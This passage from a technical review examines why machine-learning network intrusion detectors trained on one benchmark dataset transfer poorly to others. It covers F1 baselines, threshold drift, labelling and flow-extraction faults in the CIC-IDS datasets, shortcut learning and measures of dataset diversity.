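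Verkerken and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the attacks. Port scans, which were easy to detect in 2017, are missing from the 2018 data, and infiltration is more common and harder to detect there. These differences explain why the 2018 data is harder even for detectors trained on it, but they cannot explain most of the loss after a move. Tested against the same 2018 attacks, the autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.920 after training on normal traffic from 2018 and 0.643 after training on normal traffic from 2017. Attacks influenced these detectors only through the choice of settings, for which the team used labelled flows from the source, so most of the gap must come from differences in normal traffic or in how the institute recorded it.

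The test assumes that normal traffic has the same distribution in both datasets, because the institute simulated the users of both with the same software. The results suggest that the distributions differ, perhaps because the 2018 network was much larger.

### Seven detectors on four networks

Layeghy and Portmann extended the test to four datasets: BoT-IoT, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, ToN-IoT and UNSW-NB15. All four used the University of Queensland's NetFlow format with the same 43 features, which rules out the kind of naming mismatch that distorted the KDD test results. They used four supervised models with default settings: a random forest, the closely related Extra Tree classifier, a feed-forward neural network, and an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on all four.

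Layeghy and Portmann measured F1, so their scores need a baseline. A program that labels every flow an attack has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the attack share p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). Layeghy and Portmann did not make this comparison, but the last column of the table gives the baseline, calculated from their class counts. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Tested on | Trained on | Extra Tree | Random forest | Feed-forward | LSTM | Always "attack" |
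|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoT-IoT | BoT-IoT | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| BoT-IoT | CIC-2018 | 0.1 | 12.9 | 91.8 | 54.7 | 99.8 |
| BoT-IoT | ToN-IoT | 24.4 | 46.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| BoT-IoT | UNSW-NB15 | 94.8 | 7.6 | 71.4 | 81.8 | 99.8 |
| ToN-IoT | ToN-IoT | 77.6 | 77.3 | 94.0 | 76.4 | 78.0 |
| ToN-IoT | BoT-IoT | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 83.7 | 78.0 |
| ToN-IoT | CIC-2018 | 62.3 | 30.3 | 69.0 | 48.0 | 78.0 |
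| ToN-IoT | UNSW-NB15 | 73.4 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 81.4 | 78.0 |
| CIC-2018 | CIC-2018 | 84.6 | 95.4 | 46.3 | 90.2 | 21.4 |
| CIC-2018 | BoT-IoT | 22.3 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 28.2 | 21.4 |
| CIC-2018 | ToN-IoT | 44.8 | 4.5 | 57.6 | 21.8 | 21.4 |
| CIC-2018 | UNSW-NB15 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 34.9 | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| UNSW-NB15 | UNSW-NB15 | 91.7 | 92.2 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 7.6 |
| UNSW-NB15 | BoT-IoT | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
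| UNSW-NB15 | CIC-2018 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |

When the models were tested on networks they weren't trained on, only 14 of the 48 scores were higher than the score for flagging everything as an attack, and four of those 14 were higher by less than one point. Across all these networks, the models averaged 32%, while flagging everything averaged 52%.

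The comparison explains most of the apparent successes. The study's best transfer result, 94.8% for an Extra Tree trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on BoT-IoT, is below the 99.8% that flagging every flow would score. Flagging a random 90% of BoT-IoT's flows would score about the same as the Extra Tree. Even the near-perfect scores of the models trained on BoT-IoT itself don't show that those models learned to tell attacks from normal traffic, and three of the four models trained and tested on ToN-IoT did slightly worse than flagging everything.

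The baseline only shows which high F1 scores are uninformative, so a detector that scores below it can still be useful. One that caught 90% of the BoT-IoT attacks with no false alarms would score below 99.8%, but it would be valuable to an operator.

Models trained on BoT-IoT and tested on ToN-IoT scored about 85%, above the baseline of 78%, so the attack share only partly explains their scores. The feed-forward network trained on ToN-IoT scored 57.6% on the 2018 data, well above the baseline of 21.4%. The same kind of network trained on the 2018 data itself scored only 46.3%, which suggests that its training had gone badly.

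### Swapping source and target

An Extra Tree trained on UNSW-NB15 scored 94.8% on BoT-IoT, but one trained on BoT-IoT scored 4.9% on UNSW-NB15. Layeghy and Portmann found similar differences throughout their results and concluded that transfer is highly asymmetric.

Part of the asymmetry arises because normal flows are much more common in UNSW-NB15 than in BoT-IoT. A detector that caught 90% of attacks and flagged 5% of normal flows in both networks would have an F1 of 95% on BoT-IoT and 58% on UNSW-NB15. But the difference in the share of normal flows cannot by itself explain the lowest scores. Seven of the 12 transfers to UNSW-NB15 had an F1 below 1%, which means the detector caught at most 13% of attacks, whatever its false positive rate.

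Layeghy and Portmann calculated SHAP values, which measure how far each feature pushed the output towards "attack" or "normal" for a given flow. In several cases, the largest time-to-live (TTL) value in the flow almost entirely determined the output. TTL is a counter that the sender's operating system sets and each router reduces by one. When the Extra Tree trained on UNSW-NB15 ran on BoT-IoT, high values pushed its output towards "attack" and low values towards "normal". When the tree trained on BoT-IoT ran on UNSW-NB15, almost every value pushed its output towards "normal", so it missed the attacks.

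The tree trained on BoT-IoT used only that feature when it ran on ToN-IoT, where it scored 85.5%. The random forest and the feed-forward network trained on BoT-IoT matched the tree's score to two decimal places on all three other networks. Because the three models are so different, they probably gave the same answer for nearly every flow.

Layeghy and Portmann conclude that transfer fails when a simple rule based on one or a few features holds in one dataset but not in another. That is a plausible account of these models, but SHAP values only show how a model reached its answers, not why a feature differs between networks. TTL values depend on operating systems and network distance, so they could differ because the attackers changed machines or because the researchers built a different testbed.

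When a detector transfers better in one direction than the other, a difference in how much traffic the two networks cover is a better explanation than Ben-David's bound. The bound can differ between directions only through the source error, because the distance d between the networks and the error λ of the best joint classifier are the same both ways. If a hospital's traffic includes everything that a law office's does, plus image transfers, a detector trained at the hospital has seen the law office's normal traffic, but a detector trained at the law office has never seen an image transfer. The KDD results fit this explanation loosely. Training on NSL-KDD, which has 40 attack types in 148,517 connections, transferred better than training on gureKDD, which has 28 types in 2.8 million.

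### Whether anomaly detectors transfer better

Layeghy and Portmann also tested three anomaly detectors, an isolation forest and two versions of the one-class SVM. On a network they had not trained on, these lost 28 points of F1 on average, while the supervised models lost 56. Layeghy and Portmann concluded that anomaly detectors generalise better.

The two losses are not comparable, because the anomaly detectors and the supervised models were tested on different data. The anomaly detectors had done badly on datasets with very high attack shares, so Layeghy and Portmann gave them versions with equal numbers of attack and normal flows. Flagging every flow as an attack on the balanced data gives an F1 of 66.7%. The anomaly detectors averaged 42% on networks they weren't trained on and beat 66.7% in seven of 36 transfers. Compared with the F1 from flagging everything in their own test data,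 the two groups did about equally badly, with the anomaly detectors reaching 63% of that score and the supervised models 61%.

Comparing detectors by how many points they lose on a new network also favours those with low scores on their home network. The anomaly detectors averaged 70% on their home networks and the supervised models 88%. The feed-forward network trained on the 2018 data gained seven points when tested on another network, because its home score was only 46%. A program that labelled all traffic as an attack would lose nothing on balanced data.

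Other evidence on whether anomaly detectors transfer better than supervised ones is mixed. Verkerken and colleagues expected anomaly detectors to overfit less but did not test any supervised models. On the same pair of Canadian datasets, Campos's random forest, trained on the 2017 data, caught 68% of attacks in 2018 and flagged 11% of normal flows, while the isolation forest caught 36% and flagged 31%. *Cross-Dataset Temporal and Semantic Generalization of Intrusion Detection Models* (Elangovan, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) compared an autoencoder with four supervised models on four datasets from 2017 to 2024. The tree-based supervised models lost the least performance, between 6% and 23%.

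The claim that anomaly detectors catch new attacks better than supervised classifiers has good support only when normal traffic stays the same. Severo and colleagues found that an isolation forest beat a fully trained random forest on new attack types within NSL-KDD. But anomaly detectors learn only from normal traffic, which changes when they move to another network. A fair comparison would test both kinds of detector on the same flows at the same false positive rate, which the F1 tables do not allow.

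### Results from 2026

The problem persists with newer models and datasets. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained three simple supervised models on UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the random forest had an accuracy of 95.08% on UNSW-NB15 and 99.79% on ToN-IoT. When trained on one and tested on the other, its accuracy fell to 38.07% on ToN-IoT and 39.54% on UNSW-NB15.

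Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, studied detectors of a few kilobytes, small enough to run on factory equipment. They trained a decision tree and three small neural networks on Edge-IIoTset, a testbed of industrial devices. They tested the models on Gotham, which has traffic from 104 devices, and on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, from a testbed for industrial control systems. F1 was 0.97 on Edge-IIoTset, 0.18 to 0.28 on Gotham and 0.09 to 0.13 on WUSTL.

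Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a small language model that they fine-tuned on flow records written as text. They used 50,000 attack flows and 50,000 normal flows from each of two datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, in NetFlow format. The two models did equally well when trained and tested on the same network.

The next table gives recall and the false positive rate for some of these transfers. A detector that guessed at random would have the same value in both columns. RoBERTa's false positive rate of 0.78 is the published figure, but its recall and the other false positive rates are calculated from the other scores in each study.

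| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Hossain and colleagues | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT | Logistic regression | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hossain and colleagues | ToN-IoT | UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Hakim and colleagues | Edge-IIoTset | Gotham | Decision tree | 0.57 | 0.56 |
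| Hakim and colleagues | Edge-IIoTset | Gotham | LSTM | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Hakim and colleagues | Edge-IIoTset | WUSTL | Decision tree | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Hakim and colleagues | Edge-IIoTset | WUSTL | LSTM | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Atif and Ali | UNSW-NB15 | CIC-2018 | XGBoost | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Atif and Ali | UNSW-NB15 | CIC-2018 | RoBERTa | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Several of these detectors were worse than guessing, because they flagged a larger share of normal flows than of attacks. Logistic regression reached an accuracy of 77.79% on ToN-IoT, but only because it flagged practically every flow and attacks make up 78% of that test data.

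The change of network explains only part of the loss. Hossain and colleagues used every feature when they trained and tested on the same dataset, but only seven across datasets, because UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT share no others. They also converted names, such as the service, into numbers. If they numbered each dataset separately, the same service could have a different number in each, which would repeat the mismatch between NSL-KDD and gureKDD.

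The WUSTL data used in the industrial test contains no TCP flags, so Hakim and colleagues set all four flag features to zero. This measurement shift may partly explain why all four models flagged at least 98% of WUSTL's normal flows. The attacks also differed. The decision tree's strongest clue was a missing destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of attack records in the training data but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL.

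Hakim and colleagues also warn that balancing the test data can reverse which network looks harder. All four models had a higher F1 on WUSTL than on Gotham in the "balanced" samples and a lower F1 in the natural ones. Judging by the published precision and recall, the balanced samples probably still held about 37% attacks for WUSTL and 10% for Gotham. The reversal is another effect of attack share on F1.

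XGBoost's recall of 0.87 at a false positive rate of 0.27 is the best result in the table, but Atif and Ali got it by trying three sets of features and keeping the one that worked best on the target. With only the TTL features removed, XGBoost caught 3% of attacks. With packet lengths removed too, it caught 1.5%. It reached 87% only when they also removed window sizes and the server's TCP flags. F1 within the source network was 0.997 with all three sets, so an operator without labelled target data would have had no reason to prefer the one that worked. In the other direction, from the 2018 data to UNSW-NB15, XGBoost's F1 was only 0.07. Both test sets were balanced, so attack share cannot explain the difference between the two directions.

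Elangovan and colleagues found smaller drops. Their models had a macro-F1 of 0.69 to 0.78 across domains, down from between 0.84 and 0.96 in the domain they were trained on. Macro-F1 averages the scores of all classes with equal weight. With two classes, a program that flagged everything would score zero on normal traffic and so at most 0.5 overall, so these detectors could still partly tell attacks from normal traffic. However, they flagged up to 30% of normal flows. Models trained on office traffic from 2017 lost 0.20 to 0.27 of F1 on Internet of Things traffic from 2023 and 2024, but the kind of network changed along with the date.

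### Thresholds and confidence after the move

The peer-reviewed results of Verkerken and colleagues are the best evidence of how well a detector's threshold works after a move to another network. They chose each threshold on labelled data from the source network and kept it for the target. The table shows their published recall, and false positive rates calculated from their precision, recall and test set sizes. The value to the left of each arrow is for the source network.

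| Detector | Recall, 2017 to 2018 | False positive rate, 2017 to 2018 | Recall, 2018 to 2017 | False positive rate, 2018 to 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.94 → 0.78 | 0.18 → 0.60 | 0.95 → 1.00 | 0.36 → 0.92 |
| Isolation forest | 0.93 → 0.36 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.91 → 0.82 | 0.21 → 0.89 |
| Autoencoder | 0.98 → 0.90 | 0.16 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.83 | 0.23 → 0.91 |
| One-class SVM | 0.99 → 0.93 | 0.27 → 0.73 | 0.93 → 1.00 | 0.20 → 1.00 |

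Every detector raised more false alarms after the move, which suggests benign or measurement shift. The one-class SVM trained on the 2018 data had the best AUROC of any transfer, but it flagged 99.6% of normal flows in the 2017 network. Its F1 of 0.848 is what a detector would get by flagging every flow, since attacks made up 74% of the test set. The thresholds set on the original network were already lax, because the team chose them to maximize F1 on data in which nearly three quarters of the flows were attacks, where false alarms lower F1 only slightly.

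The isolation forest's F1 fell to 0.48 on the 2018 data. Its AUROC was 0.64, so no threshold could have made it a good detector. Verkerken and colleagues point out that a lower threshold would have helped. It would have raised F1, but so would flagging every flow, which scores 0.84.

A threshold set on one network can fail in opposite ways on another, depending on which network was used for training. The preprint *Numerically Stabilized Regularized Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested a logistic regression with only four features: duration, bytes in each direction and bytes per second. Trained on CIC-IDS2017, it flagged almost nothing in UNSW-NB15 and had an F1 of 0.0004. Trained on UNSW-NB15, it flagged 98% of the normal flows in CIC-IDS2017, which would be obvious to an operator, unlike the missed attacks in the first test.

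A detector can have a moderately high F1 and still barely separate attacks from normal traffic, or raise many false alarms. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* reports an F1 of 0.606 for a detector trained on CIC-IDS2017 and tested on the 2018 data, but its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. Training on the 2018 data and testing on CIC-IDS2017 gave an F1 of 0.757, but the detector flagged 19% of normal flows as attacks.

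Another preprint, *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026), tests how much a little labelled data from the target can improve a detector's performance there. In it, a random forest trained to tell distributed denial of service from normal traffic in the 2018 Canadian data was tested on two capture days of CICDDoS2019. On both days, the forest classified nearly all traffic as normal with high confidence. Its false positive rate was below 1%, its MCC was slightly negative, and its calibration error was above 0.9.

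The next step was to recalibrate the forest's probabilities with labelled flows from the start of each day and test it on the rest.

| Capture day | Labelled share of the day | Calibration error | MCC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | None | 0.93 | −0.04 | 0.006 |
| January | 1% | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| January | 10% | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| March | None | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.008 |
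| March | 1% | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| March | 10% | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.27 |

Calibration improved greatly on both days, but detection improved substantially only on the March data. The forest already ranked the March flows fairly well, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.87, so a better threshold was enough to improve detection. On the January data, the average area was about 0.55, close to chance, and stayed there.

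The calibration error did not reveal the difference because about 97% of the flows in this target were attacks. A detector that gave every flow a 97% probability of being an attack would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it could not tell attacks from normal traffic. Operators therefore need to check recall and false positives on labelled target flows, as well as whether the confidence scores look sensible.

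Labelled data from the new network does not guarantee that a detector will work well there. *IDSMorph* reports false positive rates above 45% for existing detectors even after fine-tuning on labelled target data, though the paper proposes a competing detector, so its comparison may be biased. On the March data, the recalibrated forest needed roughly 12,000 labelled flows to reach its MCC of 0.71, and it then wrongly flagged 18% of normal flows.

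## Separating new attacker techniques from faults in the data

CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 offer the best chance of telling changes in attacks apart from changes in benign traffic and from faults in the data. The two datasets share many attack tools, and independent researchers have since checked the recording and labelling of both against the raw packets.

### The same attack in two networks

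Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024), in *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, ran 1,728 experiments on this pair of datasets. They used two versions of each dataset, the original flow records and a corrected set extracted from the same packets with a different program, LycoSTand. Rosay, Cheval and colleagues (2022), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, wrote LycoSTand and used it to correct the 2017 data. Cantone and colleagues then did the same for 2018. They trained a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which draws a straight boundary between the classes. They tested each classifier on a held-back fifth of its own dataset and on all of the other year's.

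The reported average MCC was 94.63% within a dataset and 29.35% across datasets. The second figure is slightly too high, since it can be reproduced only by counting one LDA model's MCC of −15.32% as positive. With the minus sign, the average is 27.4%. The table gives averages over the four classifiers, calculated from the published scores.

| Version of the data | Trained on | MCC on the same dataset | MCC on the other year |
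|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2017 | 91.0% | 31.3% |
| Original | 2018 | 91.4% | 40.2% |
| Corrected | 2017 | 98.4% | 3.2% |
| Corrected | 2018 | 97.6% | 35.1% |

Cleaner flow records improved scores on the network used for training but not on the other network. In Campos's test, which stayed within one network and left some attack campaigns out of training, corrected 2017 data raised the best F1 on those campaigns from 0.596 to 0.949. Faults in the flow records therefore seem to explain much of the failure on new campaigns within one network, but not the failure between the two networks. The comparison between original and corrected data is rough, because the correction also changed the attack mix. Hulk, a web flooding tool, produced 17% of the attack flows in the original 2018 data and 49% in the corrected data.

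Some of the loss comes from attack shift, because some attacks appear in only one of the two years. Port scans make up 36% of the attack flows in the corrected 2017 data and do not occur in 2018. A flooding tool called HOIC makes up 29% in 2018 and does not occur in 2017. To remove this effect, Cantone and colleagues took 12 attacks that appear in both years and trained a separate detector for each, with ten normal flows for every attack flow. They repeated each experiment three times and reported the highest MCC, so the results are biased upwards.

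Most of the detectors still failed. Seven attacks transferred at least sometimes: the flooding tools GoldenEye, Hulk and LOIC, the slow attack Slowloris, password guessing against SSH and against FTP (a file transfer service), and the botnet. Four classifiers and four pairs of training and test data give 112 combinations for these seven attacks, and 40 of them had an MCC above 50%. No combination passed 50% for the other five attacks. Four of those are infiltration and the web attacks, which were hard to detect even within the same dataset because the data has few examples of them. The fifth is Slowhttptest, which ties up a web server with slow requests. Detectors easily caught it in the dataset they were trained on but never in the other one.

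Detectors trained on the original 2017 data did very well on the 2018 FTP password-guessing attack, but detectors trained on the 2018 data had an MCC below 1% on the 2017 attack. Both attacks used the same tool, Patator.

### Attacks that are too uniform

Cantone and colleagues blame the way the institute staged the attacks. Each attack ran with a particular tool and particular settings, so its flows are nearly identical. The 2018 data contains 105,550 Slowhttptest flows but only 56 distinct ones. For password guessing against FTP, packets per second takes 3,988 different values in the 4,003 flows from 2017 but only 54 in the 190,300 flows from 2018. Training on the 2017 attack therefore exposes a detector to a wide range of behaviour, while the 2018 attack covers a very narrow range that excludes the 2017 flows.

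Repetition on this scale may mean that the attack failed from the start. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) examined more than 65 attacks in seven benchmarks by hand and found some that the benchmarks' creators had launched against closed ports. A login attempt that the target refuses at once would leave very short, very similar records. Cantone and colleagues do not say whether this happened with the FTP attack.

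When attacks are uniform, classifiers can also easily recognise them from incidental features. With a single feature, the classifiers reached an average MCC of 69.7% within a dataset. Of 64 experiments with small feature sets, 34 passed 85% with four features or fewer. When the classifiers in these experiments were tested on a different dataset, the average was only 14.91%. Detectors usually transferred best with three to five of the 77 features, which suggests that the additional features mostly helped them fit the training network.

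The best evidence that the attacks themselves differed comes from the traffic rather than from detector scores. Cantone and colleagues plotted the flows of 11 attacks from the corrected data, using the two most informative features for each, and only Slowloris looked similar in both years. Detectors' MCC on Slowloris fell by 39% on average between the home dataset and the other one, compared with 84% for the other attacks. Slowloris has to hold its connections open, which may leave its operator little room to vary the traffic.

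The difference can be small. In HTTP floods sent with the tool LOIC, the average packet length is exactly 140.571429 bytes in every 2018 flow, which would fit, for instance, 984 bytes in seven packets. In 2017 the values fall into three groups. Cantone and colleagues conclude that the institute configured the tool differently.

Their general explanation for one-way transfer is that one dataset may contain only a subclass of the behaviour in the other. This fits password guessing, where training on the varied 2017 attack transferred better. It fits LOIC badly, because detectors trained on the uniform 2018 attack did almost perfectly on the corrected 2017 data, while nearly all those trained on the 2017 data scored close to zero on the 2018 data. The choice of features explains the LOIC results better. The two most informative features for the 2018 attack were the count of the flags that close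 a connection and the variation in the gaps between packets. For the 2017 attack, the most informative feature was average packet length, which the new configuration changed.

These results support the attack-shift explanation in a narrow sense. Changing the settings of the same tool, used by the same institute, was often enough to make an attack differ from what the detector had learned. The size of the loss is weaker evidence about real attackers, because a detector that has seen only one configuration of each tool is unusually fragile. An operator with records of many real intrusions might do better.

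The test also changed the normal traffic, because each detector was run on traffic from the other network's users as well as its attacks. MCC reflects both false alarms and missed attacks, so a near-zero value for one attack cannot be attributed to the attack alone.

### Audits of the benchmarks

Researchers questioned staged traffic long before the Canadian datasets existed. In 2003, Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan compared the 1999 DARPA traffic with real traffic from a university department's server and found the simulated traffic much more regular. In many attack packets the time-to-live counter stood at 126 or 253, while most normal packets had 127 or 254, presumably because the attacking machine was one router further away. An anomaly detector could use this difference to catch a new attack with few false alarms, without learning anything about intrusion. When Mahoney and Chan mixed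 real traffic into the simulation, five detectors caught fewer attacks, but for more plausible reasons.

The most detailed audit of a newer dataset is *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, by Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen. They read the source code of CICFlowMeter, the program that turned the 2017 packets into flows, and found that it closed TCP flows too early. Each side of a TCP connection sends a packet with a FIN flag when it has finished sending, and the connection closes only after both have done so, but CICFlowMeter closed the flow at the first FIN. The remaining packets became a separate flow, usually just two packets long, with the same label as the original. These leftover flows made up 25.9% of all flows in the dataset.

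The labels were also faulty, because the institute labelled every flow between the attacker's and the victim's addresses during the scheduled time as an attack. Many of these flows carried no attack. For example, the controller refused about two thirds of the botnet's connection attempts. The 2017 version of Hulk also did not work as intended. It was supposed to hold connections open for about two minutes, but it asked the server to close them. Hulk accounts for 41% of the attack flows in the original data.

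Engelen and colleagues corrected the program, rejoined the broken connections and relabelled attack flows without any data from the attacker as "attempted". In all, they rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the original flows, mostly by rejoining connections. Their table lists 447,362 attempted flows, but this is probably an error, because exactly that many normal flows disappeared when they rejoined the connections. The attack classes lost only 9,103 flows to the new label.

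They trained a random forest on three quarters of each version and tested it on the rest, counting attempted attacks as normal traffic.

| Attack | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hulk | 230,124 | 158,469 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Password guessing on a web page | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
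| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 both before and after the correction, because the classes affected by the errors are tiny. The botnet result matters most for transfer. In the original data, the random forest had learned to detect the botnet from packets with a reset flag, which a machine sends to refuse or break off a connection, so it was recognising failed connections. If the botnet's controller answered on another network, the forest would miss the botnet, and the miss would look like a change in the attacker's technique. After the correction, the absence of reset packets was a sign of the botnet.

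Part of the gain may come from moving failed attacks, which are harder to recognise, into the normal class. Engelen and colleagues also split the flows at random, so near-copies of the same attack appeared in both the training and the test data.

Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the audit to the 2018 data and found errors in how the institute launched the attacks, calculated the features, documented the data and assigned the labels. According to Cantone and colleagues, the 2022 paper found that 6.67% of labels were wrong in CIC-IDS2017 and 7.53% in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with more than 75% wrong for some attacks. An error rate of 7% is too low to explain a fall in MCC from 95% to 29% if the errors are spread evenly. But attacks are only 17% to 20% of the flows, so if all the errors concerned attacks, they would amount to more than a third of the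 attack class.

Other faults come from the design of the testbed, so relabelling cannot fix them. Flood and colleagues found that all the denial of service attacks in the 2017 data requested the same web page, the default page of the Apache web server. In 97% of these flows the server sent back within 1% of 11,595 bytes, and no normal flow had that size. In their comparison, LUCID, a neural network that reads ten features from each of the first packets in a flow, and a random forest with three features in total both reached an accuracy of 0.997. Neither needed to learn how a denial of service attack works, and both might have missed an attack on any other page.

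UNSW-NB15 has the same weakness as the old DARPA data. Flood and colleagues report that protocol and TTL alone separate its attacks from its normal traffic with 98% accuracy. This explains why several of the detectors that Layeghy and Portmann moved between networks relied mainly on TTL, and why they failed. The difference comes from the machines and the traffic generator, so an attacker elsewhere would not reproduce it.

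### Shortcut learning

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a pattern that predicts the label in its dataset but has no necessary connection with what it is meant to detect. A random forest has learned a shortcut if it identifies botnets by their refused connections or floods by the size of the Apache page.

Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, looked for shortcuts in a new dataset from a testbed of Internet of Things devices. It contains 3.6 million flows, with attacks from 126 separate recordings. A single machine sent 99.5% of the attack flows outside the ARP spoofing family (described below). The testbed's owners also recorded the attack families one after another, so addresses and timestamps could both reveal the label.

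Roy and Minu trained LightGBM (a boosted-tree method similar to XGBoost), a random forest, a neural network and a linear classifier. They kept each attack recording entirely in either the training or the test data. With 55 features that describe only behaviour, such as volumes, packet sizes and timing, LightGBM reached a macro-F1 of 92.58%. Adding timestamps raised this to 99.28%, because decision trees can use them to pick out the periods when attacks took place, a rule that would be useless on any other day. The linear classifier, which cannot pick out separate periods, gained nothing from the timestamps.

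LightGBM's score barely changed when Roy and Minu removed only the addresses, going from 88.36% with all 75 features to 88.07%. The score improved when they also removed ports and application details such as the name of the client software. This gain is uncertain because the scores varied by six to eight points between the three random splits.

The table gives recall with behavioural features only.

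| Attack | Attack flows | LightGBM | Neural network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 593,576 | 99.94% | 99.89% | 94.01% |
| Network scans | 51,155 | 99.92% | 99.83% | 91.91% |
| Database injection through a web form | 33,814 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.77% |
| Password guessing | 223 | 92.75% | 66.03% | 28.82% |
| Injection into MQTT, a messaging protocol for devices | 486 | 88.56% | 86.47% | 45.90% |
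| ARP spoofing | 61,042 | 35.66% | 35.52% | 35.48% |
| DNS beaconing | 1,611 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Floods and scans produce many connections or unusual rates, which the behavioural features capture directly. The two failures at the bottom have different causes, and neither involves a new technique, because the training and test attacks come from the same testbed.

In ARP spoofing, an attacker sends false messages about which hardware address belongs to which machine, so that other devices route their traffic through the attacker's computer. The victims, which were the testbed's data hub and 30 other devices, sent 99.7% of the flows labelled as attacks. Roy and Minu explain that this forwarded traffic blends in with ordinary local communication. The evidence of the attack is in the false messages and the changed hardware addresses, but the behavioural features include neither. Many systems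 in the 1999 DARPA evaluation missed an attack of this kind for the same reason.

All four models reached nearly the same recall on this attack, with hardly any variation between splits. Their recall is close to 37%, the hub's share of the attack flows. The models may have learned only to flag the hub's traffic, but Roy and Minu do not break recall down by sender. With timestamps, LightGBM's recall rose to 99.50%, so the attack would have looked easy to detect in a dataset with this shortcut.

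In DNS beaconing, an infected device contacts its controller through requests to the domain name system, which translates names into addresses. Each beacon was a packet of 60 to 80 bytes on the usual port, and the recordings contained about one beacon for every 665 harmless flows. A single beacon looks like any other DNS request, and a single flow record does not show the repetition. Roy and Minu recommend features that combine several flows over time but did not test any.

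With all 75 features, three of the models caught 27.78% of the beacons. Roy and Minu say that these models had memorised the attacker's address. This is plausible but untested, because going from 75 features to 55 also removed ports and application details. Recalls of 25%, 25% and 33.3% on three splits would give the 27.78% average and its standard deviation of 4.81, and such simple fractions suggest that the test data contained very few beacons.

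A detector that relies on a shortcut will fail on another network even if the attackers there do exactly the same thing, and better training data could help. If the detector's input lacks the evidence needed to recognize an attack, it fails even on the original network once the shortcuts are gone. High scores on the original network can hide both problems, and so can the near-perfect scores that Apruzzese and colleagues obtained with attacks borrowed from other networks.

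The way researchers split the data also makes it harder to tell new attacker techniques from faults in the data. When Roy and Minu split the flows at random, parts of the same recording ended up in both the training and test sets, and LightGBM's recall with all features rose from 80.60% to 93.49%. A researcher who started from the higher figure would see a larger drop on the next network and might attribute all of it to new attacker techniques.

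### Measuring diversity

If uniform data is the problem, researchers need a way to measure uniformity. Two recent projects use the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different items a collection contains. To calculate it, one fills a table with the similarity of every pair of the n flows, from 0 to 1, divides the table by n and finds its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1. The score is

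exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

For a thousand flows, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 1,000 if they have nothing in common. Five hundred copies each of two unrelated flows would score 2. The 105,550 Slowhttptest flows in the 2018 data include only 56 different ones, so their score cannot exceed 56.

*How Dataset Diversity Affects Generalization in ML-Based NIDS* (Nougnanke, Blanc and Robert, 2026) distinguishes variety within a class, variety between classes and the shift from one domain to another. It uses the Vendi score and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is 0 when they are identical and largest when they do not overlap. The paper reports sixty experiments on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with controlled levels of diversity in the training and test data, and it recommends considering diversity when choosing samples. Because all sixty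 experiments used the same dataset, they provide only indirect evidence about transfer to a different network.

Anser, François and colleagues (2025), in *TATA*, use three measures of how demanding a test set is for a detector with a given training set. They train a neural network to compress the training flows so that flows with the same label lie close together, then place the test flows in the same space. Diversity is based on the Vendi score. Proximity is high when test flows lie closer to a group with a different label than the training flows did. Scarcity is high when the test flows spread evenly over all the neighbouring groups. On both Canadian datasets, higher values went with lower detection performance.

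They then trained a program to control a testbed and generate real traffic that would raise the three measures. It could vary network conditions such as bandwidth and delay, and traffic patterns such as bursts. In this experiment it generated only normal traffic. Diversity rose by about 437%, proximity by 190% and scarcity by 136%. The macro-F1 scores of a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network each fell by nearly 30 points.

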